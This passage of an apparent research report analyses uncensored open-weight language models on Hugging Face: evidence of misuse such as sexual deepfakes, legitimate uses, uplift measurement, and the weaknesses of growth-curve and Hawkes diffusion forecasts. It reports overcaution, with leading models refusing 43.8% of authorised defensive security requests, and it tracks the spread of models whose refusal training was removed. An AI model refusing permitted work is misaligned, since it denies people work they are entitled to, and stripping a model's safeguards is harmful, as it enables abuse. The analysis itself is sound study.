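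Counting adapters of real people would also miss most of the victims. Only 44% of the items on the forum depicted celebrities, but nearly all the adapters of specific people shared there were of female celebrities. For other victims, people can use tools that need only a single photograph. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of requests to the decoy Spaces, which supports this. An analyst who tracked celebrity adapters would see a large and growing family of models but little of the abuse within schools, workplaces and circles of friends.

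Deleting a model often doesn't end its circulation. On the forum, one outside archive was the source of 98.7% of the shared models that their publishers described as sexual. Of the models from that archive, 63% had disappeared at least once from the site that first hosted them. Hub statistics don't include downloads from the archive.

### Fiction, security work and needless refusals

Many people have ordinary reasons to want a model that refuses less. The best-supported reason is fiction, which is prominent among the functions that uploaders advertise, the web services that use these models, and the traffic on OpenRouter. Adults who write erotic or violent stories about invented characters harm nobody directly. Some role-play is unacceptable, however. Lin and colleagues describe users who got around a service's ban on sexual role-play involving children.

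Security professionals also run into refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, tested how leading models respond to authorised defensive work whose wording resembles an attack. The models refused 43.8% of requests to make systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware. Telling them the work was authorised increased refusals. A defender who needs to analyse malware therefore has a good reason to try an uncensored model, but an attacker could use the same model to improve the malware. The study doesn't show how many defenders turn to uncensored models.

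This makes security tools particularly hard to classify. A program that finds weaknesses in a network can help the network's owner fix them or help an intruder get in. The 257 cybersecurity tools in the 10a Labs collection could include many used for each purpose.

Other users want fewer needless refusals. Lin and colleagues found 390 uncensored models that advertise medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which an ordinary model may refuse reasonable questions. Few of these users leave a public record. Researchers search for words such as "uncensored" and for known criminal forums, so they are more likely to find abuse and adult content than a nurse with a question about overdoses. The share of harmless use could be much higher than the application studies suggest, but nobody has measured it.

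### Measuring uplift

Even proven misuse doesn't reveal the marginal risk, because people may have been able to do the same thing with other tools. The added harm can be written as

H = N × m × (p₁ − p₀) × d,

where N is the number of users, m the share who attempt a certain harm, p₁ their chance of success with the uncensored model, p₀ their chance with the best alternative, and d the damage per success. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift.

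Suppose 10,000 people use an uncensored model and 1% of them attempt a fraud. If the model raises their chance of success from 10% to 12%, it causes 2 additional frauds. If it raises the chance to 40%, it causes 30. The number of repositories, downloads and applications could be the same in both cases. Download counts give only a rough idea of the number of users (N), and the application studies give weak evidence about the share who attempt harm (m). None of the studies of uncensored text models described here measures the increase in the chance of success (p₁ − p₀). Compliance tests don't measure it either, since a model can answer a harmful request without making the person any more likely to succeed.

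There is more evidence of uplift for image models, but it is mixed. Earlier tools for making sexual fakes required considerable skill, which limited who could use them. Cui and colleagues report that 55.8% of targets in their study were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. This is consistent with the idea that easier tools have put many more people at risk. But some of the difference comes from the choice of site, because an important earlier marketplace allowed only celebrities as targets.

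Closed services can also cause this harm on a very large scale. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The total is over 120 times the number of items in their 41-day sample, although the estimate covers a whole platform and may use a broader definition. People who lost access to open image models would therefore have had at least one alternative at that time. But the company behind a closed service can still add a filter, unlike the developer of a model that people have already downloaded.

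For text models, a randomised trial could measure uplift directly. Researchers would give one group an uncensored model and another an ordinary chatbot and a search engine, then compare how well they did on safe substitutes for harmful tasks, such as attacking a purpose-built test network. Investigators could also record the hashes of model files on seized computers to connect real cases to the graph. A match with a file on the hub would identify the repository or an exact copy of it, and the graph would show its parents and other derivatives.

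## Forecasting derivative counts with growth curves

Anyone planning for the spread of uncensored models needs to know how many derivatives a new release will get. The simplest way to forecast this is to fit a curve to the number of derivatives so far, ignoring the links in the lineage graph. Laufer and colleagues found S-shaped growth in the ten largest families, so a suitable curve may exist, but a forecaster has data from only its early part.

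### A formula from citation research

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, developed a formula for the number of citations a scientific paper collects over time. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, applied it to AI models by treating each fine-tune as a citation of its base model:

c(t) = m(exp(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

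- c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after the base model's release.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape.
- λ, the relative fitness, sets the ceiling. As t grows, Φ approaches 1 and c(t) approaches m(e^λ − 1).
- μ, the immediacy, sets the timing. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
- σ, the longevity, determines how far the growth spreads out over time.
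- m is a constant that is the same for all base models.

The reasoning behind the formula is easier to see in the growth rate, which follows by differentiation:

dc/dt = λ × P(t) × (c + m).

P(t) is a lognormal density, which rises and then slowly falls as interest builds and fades. The last factor represents preferential attachment, the tendency of popular things to attract more attention. Without m, a paper with no citations could never get its first.

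Wang and colleagues set m, the average number of references in a paper, to 30. Fine-tunes have no reference lists, so Bhandari and colleagues set it to 1. This makes early growth accelerate much more sharply. When a base model goes from one fine-tune to nine, c + m grows fivefold if m is 1, but only by about a quarter if m is 30.

Suppose m = 1, λ = 5, μ = 1 and σ = 1. After three months, (ln 3 − 1)/1 is about 0.10 and Φ(0.10) is about 0.54. The exponent is therefore about 2.7, and c is e^2.7 − 1, or about 14.

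| Months after release | Fine-tunes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 50 |
| 12 | 104 |
| 24 | 137 |
| Eventually | 147 |

Growth is fastest in the fifth and sixth months, at almost 13 fine-tunes a month, and the total reaches half its ceiling after about eight months.

### How well the curve fits

Bhandari and colleagues identified fine-tunes from tags and model names and counted them by month. They left out very old models such as GPT-2, whose dates on the hub are wrong. Just 52 of 4,121 base models (1.26%) accounted for 80% of fine-tunes. Downloads were even more concentrated, with 249 of 714,018 models (0.035%) accounting for 80%. The accuracy of a forecast of the hub's total number of fine-tunes therefore depends mostly on a few dozen base models.

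Most of the fitted curves in the paper's plots pass close to the data, but the axes are logarithmic, so an error of a factor of two looks small. The fitted parameters for the fifty base models with the most fine-tunes are much less reassuring.

| Fitted λ | Base models | Eventual number of fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, marked as a failed fit | 10 | less than 1 |
| 9 to 69 | 30 | from about 9,000 to more than 10²⁹, with a median of about 4 million |
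| above 30,000 | 10 | numbers with more than 13,000 digits |

All ten failed fits have the same parameters, which look like the fitting program's starting values. The models are six versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, two of Gemma 2, and one each of Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the failures to irregular growth. The models' age probably matters too, since they came out between July and September 2024 and the data end on 18 February 2025. So the method failed on some of the newest popular models, for which a forecast would have been most useful.

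Many of the fits the paper accepts also make no sense as forecasts. For Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, λ is 21.234, so with m = 1 the eventual number of fine-tunes is e^21.234 − 1, or about 1.7 billion. In 23 of the 30 fits in the middle group, the eventual number for a single base model exceeds the 191,072 fine-tuning links that the 2025 census found on the whole hub.

The full set of parameters for Qwen1.5-0.5B is even harder to believe. In the formula, they give about 41,000 fine-tunes after one month and 6 million after twelve, several times the number of models of any kind on the hub at the time. A curve with these parameters can't match the data, so the table may contain errors or measure time in another unit. A different unit still wouldn't make the ceiling plausible, because the ceiling depends only on λ and m.

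Part of the trouble comes from μ, which is practically zero in 27 of the 50 fits. If μ is exactly zero, Φ equals one half at t = 1 (one month) for any σ. The count at that point is e^(λ/2) − 1 and the ceiling is e^λ − 1, so the ceiling is roughly the square of the first month's count. Nothing about model development suggests such a rule. Under it, a base model with 99 fine-tunes after a month would have to end up with 9,999, and one with 999 would have to end up with 999,999.

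Spam may also have distorted the counts. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) track about 1,500 leading open language models and attribute an unusual jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam. The jump persisted even after they removed derivatives with five or fewer downloads. Qwen1.5-0.5B had come out a few months earlier, so some of its fine-tunes could be part of that spam.

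### Why early data fit very different futures

Even a curve that matches clean data perfectly can give a bad forecast. The first curve below is the earlier example. The second, with λ = 10, μ = 1.95 and σ = 1.38, has a much higher ceiling and grows later.

| Months after release | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 50 | 93 |
| 12 | 104 | 670 |
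| Eventually | 147 | 22,025 |

After three months, the curves differ by at most one fine-tune, even though one ceiling is 150 times the other. Random variation in a count of 14 is typically around four, so no statistical method could show which curve is right. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem because the available data don't determine the parameters.

Simpler curves have the same weakness. The logistic curve,

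c(t) = K ÷ (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀))),

has a ceiling K, a growth rate r and a midpoint t₀ at which the count reaches K/2. Long before the midpoint, it is almost equal to K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt). Early data can reveal the product K exp(−rt₀) but not K and t₀ separately. With r = 0.5 a month, a ceiling of 1,000 with its midpoint at month 12 gives 47 derivatives after six months. A ceiling of 10,000 with its midpoint at month 16.6 gives 50.

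The Bass curve, which researchers often use for sales of new products, distinguishes two reasons for adopting something:

dc/dt = (p + q × c/K) × (K − c).

In the Bass diffusion model, some people adopt independently, at a rate p, and others imitate earlier adopters, at a rate that depends on q. With a ceiling of K = 1,000 derivatives, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a month, a base model would gain 10 derivatives a month at first and peak at about 105 a month after nine months. Doubling K and halving p would barely change the first few months, so an analyst can't estimate the ceiling from early data.

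### The dispute over the original formula

Wang and colleagues tested their formula by fitting it to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and predicting the totals 30 years after publication. Only 6.5% of papers fell outside the predicted range. This suggests that the ranges reflected the real uncertainty, but it doesn't mean they were narrow. A range of ten to a thousand citations, for example, would often include the correct total but would usually be too wide to be useful.

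The logistic curve, the Bass curve and another S-shaped curve, the Gompertz, did much worse in this test. For more than half of the papers, they underestimated the 30-year citation total by more than two standard deviations. Papers continue to attract some citations for decades, but these curves level off too quickly.

Popular base models may have a similar long tail. Lambert and Brand found that Llama and Gemma each still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives after a year with few new releases. But newer models can displace a base model quickly. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Qwen's rose from 1% to 69% between January 2024 and February 2026.

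Other researchers soon challenged the citation results. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got a μ above 5 and a λ above 10 for 14.75% of papers, along with enormous prediction errors. If time is in years, such a paper reaches its characteristic time at least 148 years after publication, and with m = 30 its ceiling is more than 660,000 citations. They found that using a paper's early citation count as an estimate of its later total worked better than the formula.

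The original team replied in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014) that the errors came from overfitting, or fitting the parameters to noise in the data. They argued that standard regularization would prevent this, and that the formula beat the simple approach even without it. The two sides still disagree about that comparison, but both accept that the unconstrained formula can produce large errors for some papers. The same problem is more severe for the fifty base models.

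Regularization penalizes implausible parameters. One version adds (λ − λ̄)²/τ² to the fitting error, where λ̄ and τ are the average and standard deviation of λ among earlier base models. If λ̄ is 5 and τ is 1.5, the second curve in the table above has a penalty of 11 and the first has none, so the forecast moves towards the first.

This is a sensible choice for a typical base model, but the forecast will be too low for the rare breakouts that account for most fine-tunes. An analyst who mainly cares about the total should therefore report a range with a long upper tail, not just the most likely curve.

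### The forecast for DeepSeek-R1

Bhandari and colleagues also used the formula to forecast downloads. From 20 days of data on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, they expected 1.3 billion cumulative downloads within 75 days of its release, by 5 April. This forecast can be checked against later records.

The dataset *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) includes a snapshot from 11 March, day 50, with 5,575,355 total downloads and 3,210,708 in the previous month. The difference, about 2.4 million, is the number of downloads by day 20. An analyst with that number could have extended a straight line from zero through it.

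| Date | Day | Recorded downloads | Straight line from the first 20 days | Citation formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2025 | 50 | 5.6 million | 5.9 million | not given |
| 5 April 2025 | 75 | between 5.6 and 10.9 million | 8.9 million | 1,300 million |
| 17 September 2025 | 240 | 10.9 million | 28 million | at least 1,300 million |
| 23 May 2026 | 488 | 24.8 million | 58 million | at least 1,300 million |

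The September figure comes from Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and the May 2026 figure comes from Lambert and Brand. No count for day 75 is available here, but cumulative downloads that day must have been between the March and September totals, so the forecast was about 120 to 230 times too high. Continuing the download rate from the month before 11 March gives a more plausible estimate of 8.3 million for day 75.

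The straight-line forecast was off by 6% at day 50, but later predicted more than twice the actual number of downloads. Downloads slowed to about 28,000 a day between March and September, then averaged about 56,000 a day until May 2026. If the sources counted downloads the same way, a curve that levelled off in September would have missed this second rise.

The forecast was also implausible when it was made. All the language models that Lambert and Brand track had a combined 339 million downloads in March 2025, so one model would have needed almost four times as many in 75 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* later reported 1.7 billion downloads for the entire hub since 2020. The forecast equals three quarters of that, although the comparison is loose because the paper excludes repeat downloads on the same day. The most downloaded model in the March snapshot had 2.17 billion downloads in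 raw public counts.

The data came from a few weeks of exceptional growth. In late January, the Hugging Face user fdaudens reported that total downloads of DeepSeek models and their derivatives had risen by 30% in a day to 4 million. Growth at that rate for 25 days would multiply a total by about 700. The exponential in the citation formula magnifies errors from fitting it to such a period. With m = 1, a total of 1.3 billion requires an exponent of 21.0 and 8 million requires 15.9, so overestimating the exponent by about a third is enough to produce the whole error.

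By 2 February, fdaudens had counted 2 million downloads for the original R1 models and over 6 million for more than 800 derivatives, so a better forecast of R1's own downloads would still have missed most of its distribution.

### Comparing a model with others of the same age

Linear extrapolation isn't always this accurate. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 downloads after a week, which would project to 1.4 million after 60 days, but Lambert and Brand recorded 6.3 million.

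They compare models with a measure called the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM:

RAM(t) = D(t) ÷ C₁₀(t).

D(t) is a model's download count t days after release. C₁₀(t) is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models of similar size. Using the tenth-highest count keeps a few extremely popular models from distorting the comparison.

The same data can be used to make forecasts. For models with 1 to 5 billion parameters, the tenth-highest count rises from 24,000 after a week to 1.5 million after 60 days, a factor of about 62. Multiplying Qwen3.5-4B's first-week count by 62 gives about 10 million, which is still too high but much closer than the straight-line forecast.

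This amounts to assuming that a model's RAM stays constant. The case studies in *The ATOM Report* show how far wrong that can be.

| Model | RAM after a week | Later RAM | Error of a constant-RAM forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 19.19 | 20.31 after 180 days | about 6% too low |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 4.16 | 0.78 after 90 days | 5.3 times too high |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.64 | 9.55 after 90 days | 5.8 times too low |
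| DeepSeek OCR | 12.68 | 2.30 after 180 days | 5.5 times too high |

Lambert and Brand chose these models because they were notable, so the errors aren't typical of all releases. The comparison also benefits from hindsight, because they picked the reference models from those that had become popular by 2026. Nobody knows in the first week which current releases will become popular. A fair test would use only reference models that were already known on the day of the forecast.

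Another approach is to predict a model's popularity from its features. *Learning From the Best* (2026) trains classifiers to separate popular from unpopular models on Hugging Face, using 31 features of 66,909 models. The features cover documentation, the repository, the platform and technical details. These classifiers don't estimate how many derivatives a model will have by a given date, but the features could help set a starting estimate for λ if the analyst records them at release. In later records, good documentation could be a result of popularity rather than a cause, because uploaders may improve it after a model gains downloads.

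### What this means for uncensored models

There is less data for forecasting uncensored derivatives. Many base models have only a handful of them in their first months, and one busy account can double the count in an afternoon. An analyst should therefore begin with a broad group, such as all uncensored originals from one model generation, before forecasting individual base models.

Outside events cause larger errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't account for "second acts", such as the new attention to older superconductivity papers after a discovery in the 1980s. The tool that automated refusal removal in November 2025 probably brought similar new attention to older base models.

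The production figures from 10a Labs allow a rough backtest. Through October 2025, people had published an average of about 89 uncensored originals a month. Projecting that rate forward would have predicted about 400 over the next four and a half months, but people published 1,521. Extending the exponential growth that Lin and colleagues found up to March 2025 would have given a forecast about three times too high by early 2026.

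A proper backtest would include every base model above a fixed standard that was released at least a year earlier, including those with no derivatives. It would fit the curves to each model's first three months, predict the count at month twelve, and compare the errors with those of a straight line and a same-age comparison. The ratio of predicted to actual counts is a better measure than the difference, which a few very large families would dominate. Models with no derivatives need an adjustment, such as adding one to both counts. The test also needs snapshots saved at the time, because later deletions would bias the counts.

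Bhandari and colleagues report no such test for fine-tunes. Until the citation formula passes one, a recent rate or a same-age comparison is safer for forecasting the next month or two. For a year ahead, an analyst should give separate forecasts with and without a major new release or tool, since no curve fitted to earlier counts can predict when one will arrive. Cascade and epidemic models also use information about which uploads trigger others, but they too must be tested against these simple baselines.

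## Testing network diffusion models as forecasts of uncensored-model spread

A growth curve can fit equally well whether ten people independently decide to uncensor a model or one person's upload prompts nine others to copy it. Network diffusion models are meant to separate these cases. If uploads trigger enough further uploads, growth can continue without an outside cause; otherwise, a forecaster mainly needs to know when new base models and tools will arrive.

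### Three kinds of diffusion model

In an independent cascade model, each newly active member of a network gets one chance to activate each neighbour, and succeeds with probability p. On a hub, the members would be accounts. If 40 accounts notice Alder-Uncensored and each has a 5% chance of repackaging it, we expect two copies, and more accounts may then notice each copy. The hub's public records show who copied a model but not who saw it and didn't copy it, so an analyst couldn't distinguish 40 viewers with a 5% chance from 400 viewers with a 0.5% chance.

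Epidemic models divide a population of size N into people who can still catch a disease (S), people who are infectious (I) and people who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N and dI/dt = βSI/N − γI.

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on, and γ is the rate of recovery. Early in an outbreak, each case infects β/γ others on average. Accounts make more sense as the population than base models do, because an uncensored Alder can't infect another base model; a person has to uncensor each one. An account becomes infectious when it starts publishing uncensored models and recovers when it stops. Nobody knows how many accounts might ever start, so N would be a guess.

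The logistic and Bass curves are simple relatives of the epidemic model. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both to the number of home solar installations. The Bass curve's extra term for outside influence came out at about zero, so the two curves fitted equally well. This result suggests imitation, but a good fit doesn't prove it, because people who respond separately to the same change, such as a price cut, can produce a similar curve.

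A Hawkes process describes the rate of events over time. It is common in research on earthquakes and financial markets, according to a review by Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ(t) + Σφ(t − tᵢ),

where the sum covers all earlier events, at times tᵢ. On a hub, μ(t) is the rate of uploads with an outside cause, such as a new base model, and φ describes how much each earlier upload raises the rate and how quickly the effect fades. The branching ratio n is the average number of further uploads that one upload triggers directly, or the total area under φ. If φ(x) = αe^(−δx), then n = α/δ. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 per day, for example, n is 0.4, and half of the triggered uploads arrive within 14 days.

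Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, show how n determines the size of a cascade. If A uploads have outside causes, they trigger An others, which trigger An² more, and so on. When n is below one, the sum is finite:

total events = A(1 + n + n² + …) = A ÷ (1 − n).

With n = 0.4, 100 outside arrivals lead to 167 uploads in all, and with n = 0.9 they lead to 1,000. If n is above one, the expected total has no limit, at least until people or models run out.

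Seismologists can't see which earthquake triggered which aftershock, so they have to infer n from the timing. They choose the parameters that maximise the log-likelihood, Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫λ(t)dt. Rizoiu and colleagues warn that this calculation can stop at a local maximum, and that events from before the data begins may have triggered some of the recorded ones.

A lineage graph has the advantage of showing some of the branching directly. But a parent link records where the weights came from, not what prompted the upload. If someone sees a popular uncensored version of Alder and decides to uncensor a different base model, the first model influenced the second, but the graph has no edge between them.

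### The closest existing evidence

Nobody seems to have fitted any of these three models to uncensored derivatives. In the closest forecasting test, *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) predicted daily likes for 12 well-known language-model repositories on Hugging Face. They gave five methods the first five days of a period on the hub's trending list and forecast the next five. The Bass model came last, with an average error of 0.58 on a logarithmic scale, roughly a factor of 1.8. Their own method, a neural network, had an error of 0.38, about a factor of 1.5. Its error rose by 13% when they removed data on similar repositories, which supports comparing a new model with earlier ones.

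The test is small and somewhat easier than real forecasting. Zhou and colleagues kept only the 24 of 44 trending periods that lasted at least ten days, and a forecaster on day five wouldn't know which periods would last that long. They also didn't compare the methods with a simple rule such as repeating the last day's count.

Research on security flaws gives some idea of how often a harmful property passes from model to model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Only 136 had recorded children. The database had also flagged 43 of these 419 children, or about one for every 400 models followed. The true number is probably higher because many derivatives had never been scanned. But even if all 419 had inherited a flaw, the branching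 ratio would be only 0.025.

The same flagged models appeared in 5,040 code repositories on GitHub, so they spread much more through direct use than through descendants. Uncensored models may spread differently because, unlike a security flaw, the lack of censorship is something people look for.

Flaws spread further in ordinary software. *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, 2026) examined about 1.08 million JavaScript packages and found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability somewhere in their dependency network. The study gathered only 1,515 reported vulnerabilities, so a typical one could affect many packages. Installing a package usually fetches its dependencies afresh, so both flaws and fixes can reach the packages that depend on them. A derivative model contains its own copy of the weights, so later changes to the parent don't affect it. A contagion rate estimated from software would therefore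 be a poor substitute for one measured on models.

The hub's overall structure also suggests that derivatives rarely become sources themselves. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, built a lineage graph of 685,139 models from February 2026. Only 29,286 had both a parent and a derivative, which is less than 5% of all derivatives. For each of these, they looked at the models that appeared over the next 90 days and calculated

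(X − Z) ÷ (X + Y + Z),

where X is the number made only from the model in question, Z the number made only from its parents, and Y the number made from both. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. Even when a derivative does have children, then, most people go back to its parent.

Wei and colleagues also found that the number of children per model roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92. A pure power law with an exponent below 2 has no finite average. A finite hub does have an average, but a few very popular models dominate that average. An estimate of n from one year could be far off in the next because a new model became extremely popular.

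A Hawkes process also assumes that each upload makes further uploads more likely, whereas derivatives of the same model may compete. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) analysed 66,935 derivatives of popular base models from 2024. Other things being equal, a derivative released 100 days later received about 10% fewer likes, and doubling the number of rival releases in the same week was associated with about 5% fewer. If uploaders care about recognition, a crowded model family might discourage some of them. Likes are only indirect evidence of such discouragement, and the study excluded most derivatives with almost no likes or downloads.

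### A rough branching estimate

Published counts allow a rough estimate for uncensored models. In the table, the originals are the models that Lin and colleagues classed as trained or directly modified.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 3,471 | 2,168 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 8,644 |
| Merges | 547 | 744 |
| Copies per original | 2.35 | 3.99 |
| Merges per original | 0.16 | 0.34 |
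| All uploads per original | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Lin and colleagues' ratios may be higher partly because their list includes copies of popular base models that never had refusal training. The counts from 10a Labs fit the question better.

Copies seldom have derivatives of their own, so the process normally stops after one step. The figure of 2.35 copies per original is therefore not a branching ratio, and it doesn't imply explosive growth. Suppose each original triggers r further originals and 2.35 copies, and the copies trigger nothing. Then 100 originals with outside causes lead to a total of 100 ÷ (1 − r) originals, each with 2.35 copies. Whether growth can sustain itself depends only on r, regardless of the number of copies per original.

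Treating all uploads alike is equally misleading. 10a Labs' 12,182 models include 3,471 originals and 8,711 copies and merges, so the average upload has 8,711 ÷ 12,182 = 0.715 recorded offspring. The formula then gives the right total, 3,471 ÷ (1 − 0.715) ≈ 12,180, but it implies many generations of copies of copies, which would keep arriving long after people stopped making originals. In fact, most copies are direct children of an original.

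This average also couldn't have reached one, because a finite dataset always contains fewer links than uploads if each upload has at most one triggering parent. Suppose each model in a cascade has exactly two children, giving generations of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The true branching ratio is 2, but there are only 14 links among the 15 models, an average of 0.93, because the newest generation hasn't had time to produce children. To avoid this error, an analyst should count each model's offspring within a fixed period, such as 180 days, and leave out models younger than that.

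The largest gap in the estimate is r. 10a Labs counts a new uncensored model as an original even if someone made it by further training an existing uncensored model, so the data don't show how many of the 3,471 originals had outside causes. As a rough stand-in, the hub census by Laufer and colleagues found that about 21% of fine-tunes have a parent that is itself a fine-tune. If 21% of the originals came from other uncensored models, about 2,740 had outside causes, and each of those led to an average of 4.4 uploads in total. If 50% did, the average would be 7.

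Other routes leave no link between models. Lin and colleagues found 11 datasets of toxic text whose creators said an uncensored model had written it. People can train new models on such data without reusing the uncensored model's weights. People also learn methods from each other, which lineage graphs don't record. Merged models can also be merged again, and one uncensored model in Lin and colleagues' study combined six others in three stages.

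Still, the available figures suggest that lasting growth comes mainly from new base models and better tools. For contagion alone to sustain growth, each original would have to lead to at least one more original on average, directly or through merges. Nothing in the published counts suggests a rate that high. A study could settle this by tracing the parents of a random sample of a few hundred originals.

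### How outside events can look like contagion

Fitting a Hawkes process to upload dates could easily give the wrong answer. 10a Labs counted about 89 originals a month before the refusal-removal tool of November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. Suppose all these uploads were independent, so the true n is zero, and only the outside rate jumped. Over the 26.5 months, the monthly count would average about 131 with a variance of about 8,900.

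In a Hawkes process with a constant outside rate, the variance of counts over long periods divided by their average is 1 ÷ (1 − n)². Here the ratio is about 68, so an analyst who assumed a constant outside rate would get n = 1 − 1/√68, or about 0.88, and conclude that earlier uploads triggered most of the uploads, although no upload triggered another.

Researchers have run into the same problem with financial data. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) describes a test on events with no self-excitation and an outside rate that shifted over time. The fitted branching ratio was close to one for almost the whole 14-year period, and a standard check of fit didn't reveal the error. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) recounts a related dispute, in which assuming a constant outside rate made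 markets seem close to the critical value of one, but later estimates that let the rate vary rejected this.

Estimates of n can also be too high when n changes over time. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) simulated data in which n was normally 0.65 but rose temporarily, averaging 0.79 over time. The median estimate was 0.96, and in 86% of the simulated datasets a test couldn't rule out a value of one.

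Sudden outside attention is common for AI software. *Launch-Day Diffusion* (2025) followed 138 mentions of code repositories on Hacker News, a technology news site. The repositories gained an average of 121 stars on GitHub within a day and 289 within a week. Some of these stars might have come anyway, since developers often publicise a launch in several places. If a diffusion model doesn't account for the launch, the burst could be misread as people imitating one another. On a hub, one account working through a list of base models could produce a similar burst.

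A better model would let the outside rate depend on known events:

μ(t) = a + Σ bₖ g(t − sₖ),

where sₖ is the release date of a base model or tool, bₖ is the size of its effect and g describes how the effect fades. The analyst should choose g in advance and keep it simple, because a very flexible outside rate could absorb real contagion as well. Even a good version of this model would need the dates and effects of future releases to make a forecast.

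### A backtest around November 2025

Projecting the average of 89 originals a month forward from October 2025 gave about 400 for the next four and a half months, but people published 1,521. The average may have been slightly out of date, since people made about 106 originals by other means in November. Using 106 a month would have given a forecast of 477, still less than a third of the actual number.

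A Hawkes model fitted to the earlier data would have done little better. If its parameters stay constant and n is below one, its forecast soon returns to the average past rate. The branching ratio mainly affects the uncertainty. For an expected count of 400, the standard deviation is roughly 20 ÷ (1 − n):

| Branching ratio | Standard deviation | Range of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 360–440 |
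| 0.5 | 40 | 320–480 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 0–800 |
| 0.96 | 500 | 0–1,400 |

Even with n at 0.96, the range wouldn't have included 1,521, and it would have been too wide to be very useful. An independent cascade or epidemic model would have failed for a similar reason. Both estimate how likely people are to copy each other under past conditions, but the tool changed how much work it took to make an original.

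Updating the forecast would have helped much more than adding contagion. About 238 originals appeared in November. A forecaster who projected that monthly rate forward at the end of the month would have expected 833 over the remaining three and a half months. The actual number was 1,283, so the forecast would still have been too low, but only by a factor of 1.5.

This is one forecast date, chosen because we already know something unusual happened, so the errors aren't typical. The counts also come from a single collection in March 2026, so deletions exaggerate the jump.

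### Designing a fair test

For a proper test, analysts would need to fix in writing how they define an uncensored original, a copy and a merge, and which search terms, classifier and compliance threshold they use. They would also need monthly snapshots that keep deleted models.

Analysts should then make forecasts on the first day of every month, using only what was known that day. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), a study of how new words spread between countries, shows how easily later information can enter a forecast test. Its test held back one country's data, but the model took its starting point from that country's own first three years. The study therefore reports the result as a check for leakage and draws no conclusion about diffusion from it. A hub forecast would have the same problem if analysts selected base models because they later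 became popular, or used a label that an uploader added after the forecast date. The study also recommends stating the prediction target before looking at the scores, so that analysts can't choose whichever target makes their model look good.

Each diffusion model should compete against several simpler forecasts:

- last month's count, repeated
- the average of the last three months
- the typical count for earlier base models of the same age
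- the same model with contagion switched off (φ = 0)

The most informative comparison is between a Hawkes model that includes release dates and the same model without φ, its contagion term. If the full model forecasts no better, the contagion term hasn't improved the forecast.

Forecasters should give ranges as well as single numbers. Zhou and colleagues score these ranges with the pinball loss. If a forecaster puts a share u of the probability below the value q, and the result is x, the loss is u(x − q) when x is at least q and (1 − u)(q − x) when x is below q. Lower scores are better. Averaging the loss over many values of u approximates the continuous ranked probability score, which rates the whole distribution.

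Take two forecasters in October 2025. The cautious one puts the 90th percentile at 1,200 originals, and the confident one puts it at 450.

| Actual number | Loss at 450 | Loss at 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 80 |
| 1,521 | 964 | 289 |

The cautious forecaster loses 75 more points in a normal period but 675 fewer after a jump, so it does better on average if jumps occur in more than 10% of periods. After 22 months without a jump, a crude rule of thumb, 1/(months + 2), gives a 4% chance per month, or about 17% over four and a half months. On that basis, the wider range was reasonable even without any hint that a tool was coming.

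A test across many base models should also score forecasts on the logarithm of one plus the count, to limit the influence of large families, and report how often the results fall inside the stated ranges. An 80% range that contains the result only half the time is too narrow, even if the central forecast is accurate.

Backtests can't fully prevent hindsight, because anyone designing a model today knows about November 2025. Forecasters should therefore also register new forecasts in advance by publishing the numbers, code and scoring rule with a date stamp. Someone else should calculate the scores. Independent results will accumulate slowly, since two years of monthly forecasts, each covering the next four months, provide 24 scores but only six periods that don't overlap. Adding base models helps less than it seems to, because a new tool can affect all of them at once.

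### What to forecast

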